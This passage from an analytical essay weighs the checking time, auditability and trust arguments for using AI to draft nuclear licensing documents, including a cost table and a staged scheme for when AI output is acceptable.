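That is just over five weeks of full-time work for one person. The department's four to six weeks are for a team, whose size it doesn't give. The table compares the checking time with drafting by one person or by three people over five weeks, at 40 hours a week:

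| Time per claim | Hours of checking | Hours saved if drafting takes 200 hours | Hours saved if drafting takes 600 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 52 | 148 | 548 |
| 2 minutes | 208 | −8 | 392 |
| 5 minutes | 520 | −320 | 80 |
| 10 minutes | 1,040 | −840 | −440 |

The break-even point is 1.9 minutes per claim for a single author and 5.8 minutes for a team of three. These figures are illustrative and exclude the time spent correcting errors.

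Checking time should count against the AI even though human drafts need checking too, because a human author normally looks at the source while writing each claim. The independent checker is then the second person to look. With an AI draft, no person has looked at the source yet. The hours in the table are for that first look, and the independent check is additional in both cases. If the firm counts the independent checker's look as both, it saves all the drafting time, but only one person has checked each claim against the source instead of two.

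Guerra and Khlaaf support their claim with a 2025 trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. The trial shows that people can lose time with AI, but it tested early-2025 tools on software work, so the result may not hold for nuclear engineers.

The time saved depends mostly on how quickly someone can verify each claim. Checking a claim might take 30 seconds if its citation opens the right page at the right line, but could take ten minutes if the engineer has only a list of documents. If a program could reliably confirm four-fifths of the claims, for instance because a script had copied their numbers from a database, engineers would need about 42 hours to check the rest at two minutes each.

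Auditability therefore affects adoption mainly by changing how long it takes to check the outputs. A firm that checks properly gains little from a draft it can't trace and may decide that AI isn't worth using, while a firm that doesn't check saves the full drafting time either way. Widespread adoption is thus no evidence that the outputs are auditable, and a careful firm may lose work to a careless one that promises faster delivery.

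Published savings may not cover all the work involved. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft and Nvidia announce AI partnership to fast-track nuclear power plants*, Microsoft says its AI cut the permitting workload of the reactor company Aalo Atomics by 92% and saves an estimated $80 million a year. If that workload covers only drafting, the 92% figure is plausible but incomplete. Idaho's estimate of a 50% saving may be incomplete for the same reason.

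A reviewing agent could reduce the hours people spend on review, but only if it catches enough errors that engineers can skip checking the claims it passes. In the experiment with Django patches, AI reviewers at high effort still accepted about half of the incorrect patches.

Some of the checking may move to the regulator. The NRC expects a large increase in applications for advanced reactors, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Power*. If applicants can also produce chapters in a day, NRC staff will have more pages to read and more questions to send back. The NRC also uses AI, and Graham (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* that it is shortening reviews. If the models share an error, it could get through the AI drafting, the applicant's AI review and the NRC's AI-assisted review.

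### Could good results replace records?

Some people think that engineers ask for the wrong kind of assurance, and that an AI should earn trust through its results.

In the mildest form of this view, an opaque system may generate anything as long as somebody verifies every output. Tan's geometry gate and the Lean proof checker work this way. Where a sound checker covers the whole requirement, it is hard to see what knowing more about the AI would add. But this still requires auditability, because a later reader must be able to see what the checker tested and that the artefact passed.

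Pradas-Gómez and colleagues expect resistance to probabilistic agents in certification work, and argue that people should judge these agents by how well they do on task evaluations, not by whether they behave like deterministic software. They cite von Neumann, who showed in 1956 how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts, and neural networks, which critics dismissed in 1969 for their limitations but which prevailed once there was enough data and computing power. They add that an agent's ability to cope with an unexpected file format comes from the same source as its occasional errors, so engineers can't eliminate the errors without losing the flexibility.

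The history is a reason not to reject agents on principle, but it doesn't show that a particular agent is good enough. Von Neumann's method used redundancy, which works much less well if the parts fail together, as language models tend to. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues want to drop the demand for determinism, but their own requirements still include keeping records.

The most general argument comes from philosophy. London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that demonstrated accuracy can matter more than explanation when doctors decide whether to use an AI system. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilizes mood, but careful trials showed that both drugs helped.

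*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends a related view called *computational reliabilism*. People can be justified in believing the results of a computation they can't follow if the process that produced them is reliable. Evidence for reliability can come from verification and validation, tests of whether results hold up under different assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

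Critics answer that this evidence doesn't transfer to novel, one-off designs. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, and researchers can track whether thousands of patients recover. But a firm builds a particular reactor only once or a few times, and an error in its safety analysis may have no visible effect for decades, until the kind of rare accident it analyzed occurs. Such designs therefore accumulate little of the track record that reliabilism needs. Statistical testing has the same problem when the test cases don't resemble the actual task.

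A reliabilist could reply that a novel reactor still consists largely of familiar tasks. Converting pounds of force to newtons is the same for a new engine as for an old one, so a firm can test an agent on thousands of conversions and trust the result. This reply is stronger for routine steps than for the parts that make the design novel. In the Idaho trial, the AI gave a gas-cooled reactor features of other reactor types, a tendency that an excellent record on ordinary reactors might not have revealed.

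For now, nuclear AI tools also lack the tests that would establish a track record. Atomic Canyon itself said in 2025 that existing AI benchmarks were insufficient for nuclear work, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*.

Suppose an AI wrote licensing chapters that never contained an error. A reliabilist would accept them once the track record was long enough. Someone who wants every output verified would keep checking, but only because nobody could be sure in advance that the next chapter was correct. Guerra and Khlaaf would still object, because the people running the plant would not have worked through the plant's hazards themselves.

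Much of the dispute is therefore over what the evidence must cover. Reliabilists accept evidence about the process, while their critics want evidence about the specific reactor and chapter. More testing could narrow that gap, at least for routine tasks, but it could not settle the dispute with Guerra and Khlaaf, who want licensing to produce understanding as well as correct documents. To answer them, a firm would have to show that its engineers understand the plant, for example by having them explain and defend the chapter without the AI.

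### From first draft to final safety evidence

The positions are easier to reconcile if they apply to different stages of the work. A wrong value costs much less in an early draft than in a document on which a regulator relies:

| Stage | Likely result of an undetected error | Reasonable basis for accepting AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for documents | An engineer opens the wrong report | A link to the source |
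| Comparing early design options | The firm spends time on a poor option | A good record on similar tasks, plus spot checks |
| First full draft | Reviewers lose time and may miss the error | A source for each claim and a list of gaps |
| Final safety evidence | People rely on a protection that isn't there | A check of each safety claim, a full record and an engineer who can defend it |

The case for judging AI by its results is strong at the top of the table. An engineer comparing twenty possible pipe routes doesn't need documentation for each, because the firm will discard nineteen and analyse the last one properly. At the bottom of the table, good average results aren't enough, because the regulator has to accept the particular chapter and someone may have to explain it forty years later.

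An AI output accepted for low-stakes work can later be reused in safety-critical work without being checked again. Suppose an AI estimates a load of 60 kN for an early sketch of a walkway, and an engineer rightly accepts it as good enough for a sketch. Two years later, the same figure is in the final stress report. Nobody checks it, because it has been in the project files since the beginning and looks like an established fact. A safety claim now depends on a number supported only well enough for a sketch, even though no single decision was careless.

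Firms can prevent this by marking AI-drafted values as unverified and removing the mark only after a check that suits the new use. They should also log sources from the first draft, even though they aren't required at that stage. Software can do this with almost no effort at the time, whereas an engineer may need an afternoon to trace a two-year-old figure. The Department of Energy hopes to use Gordian's architecture for more chapters of final safety analysis reports, where the standard for a first issue will no longer be enough.
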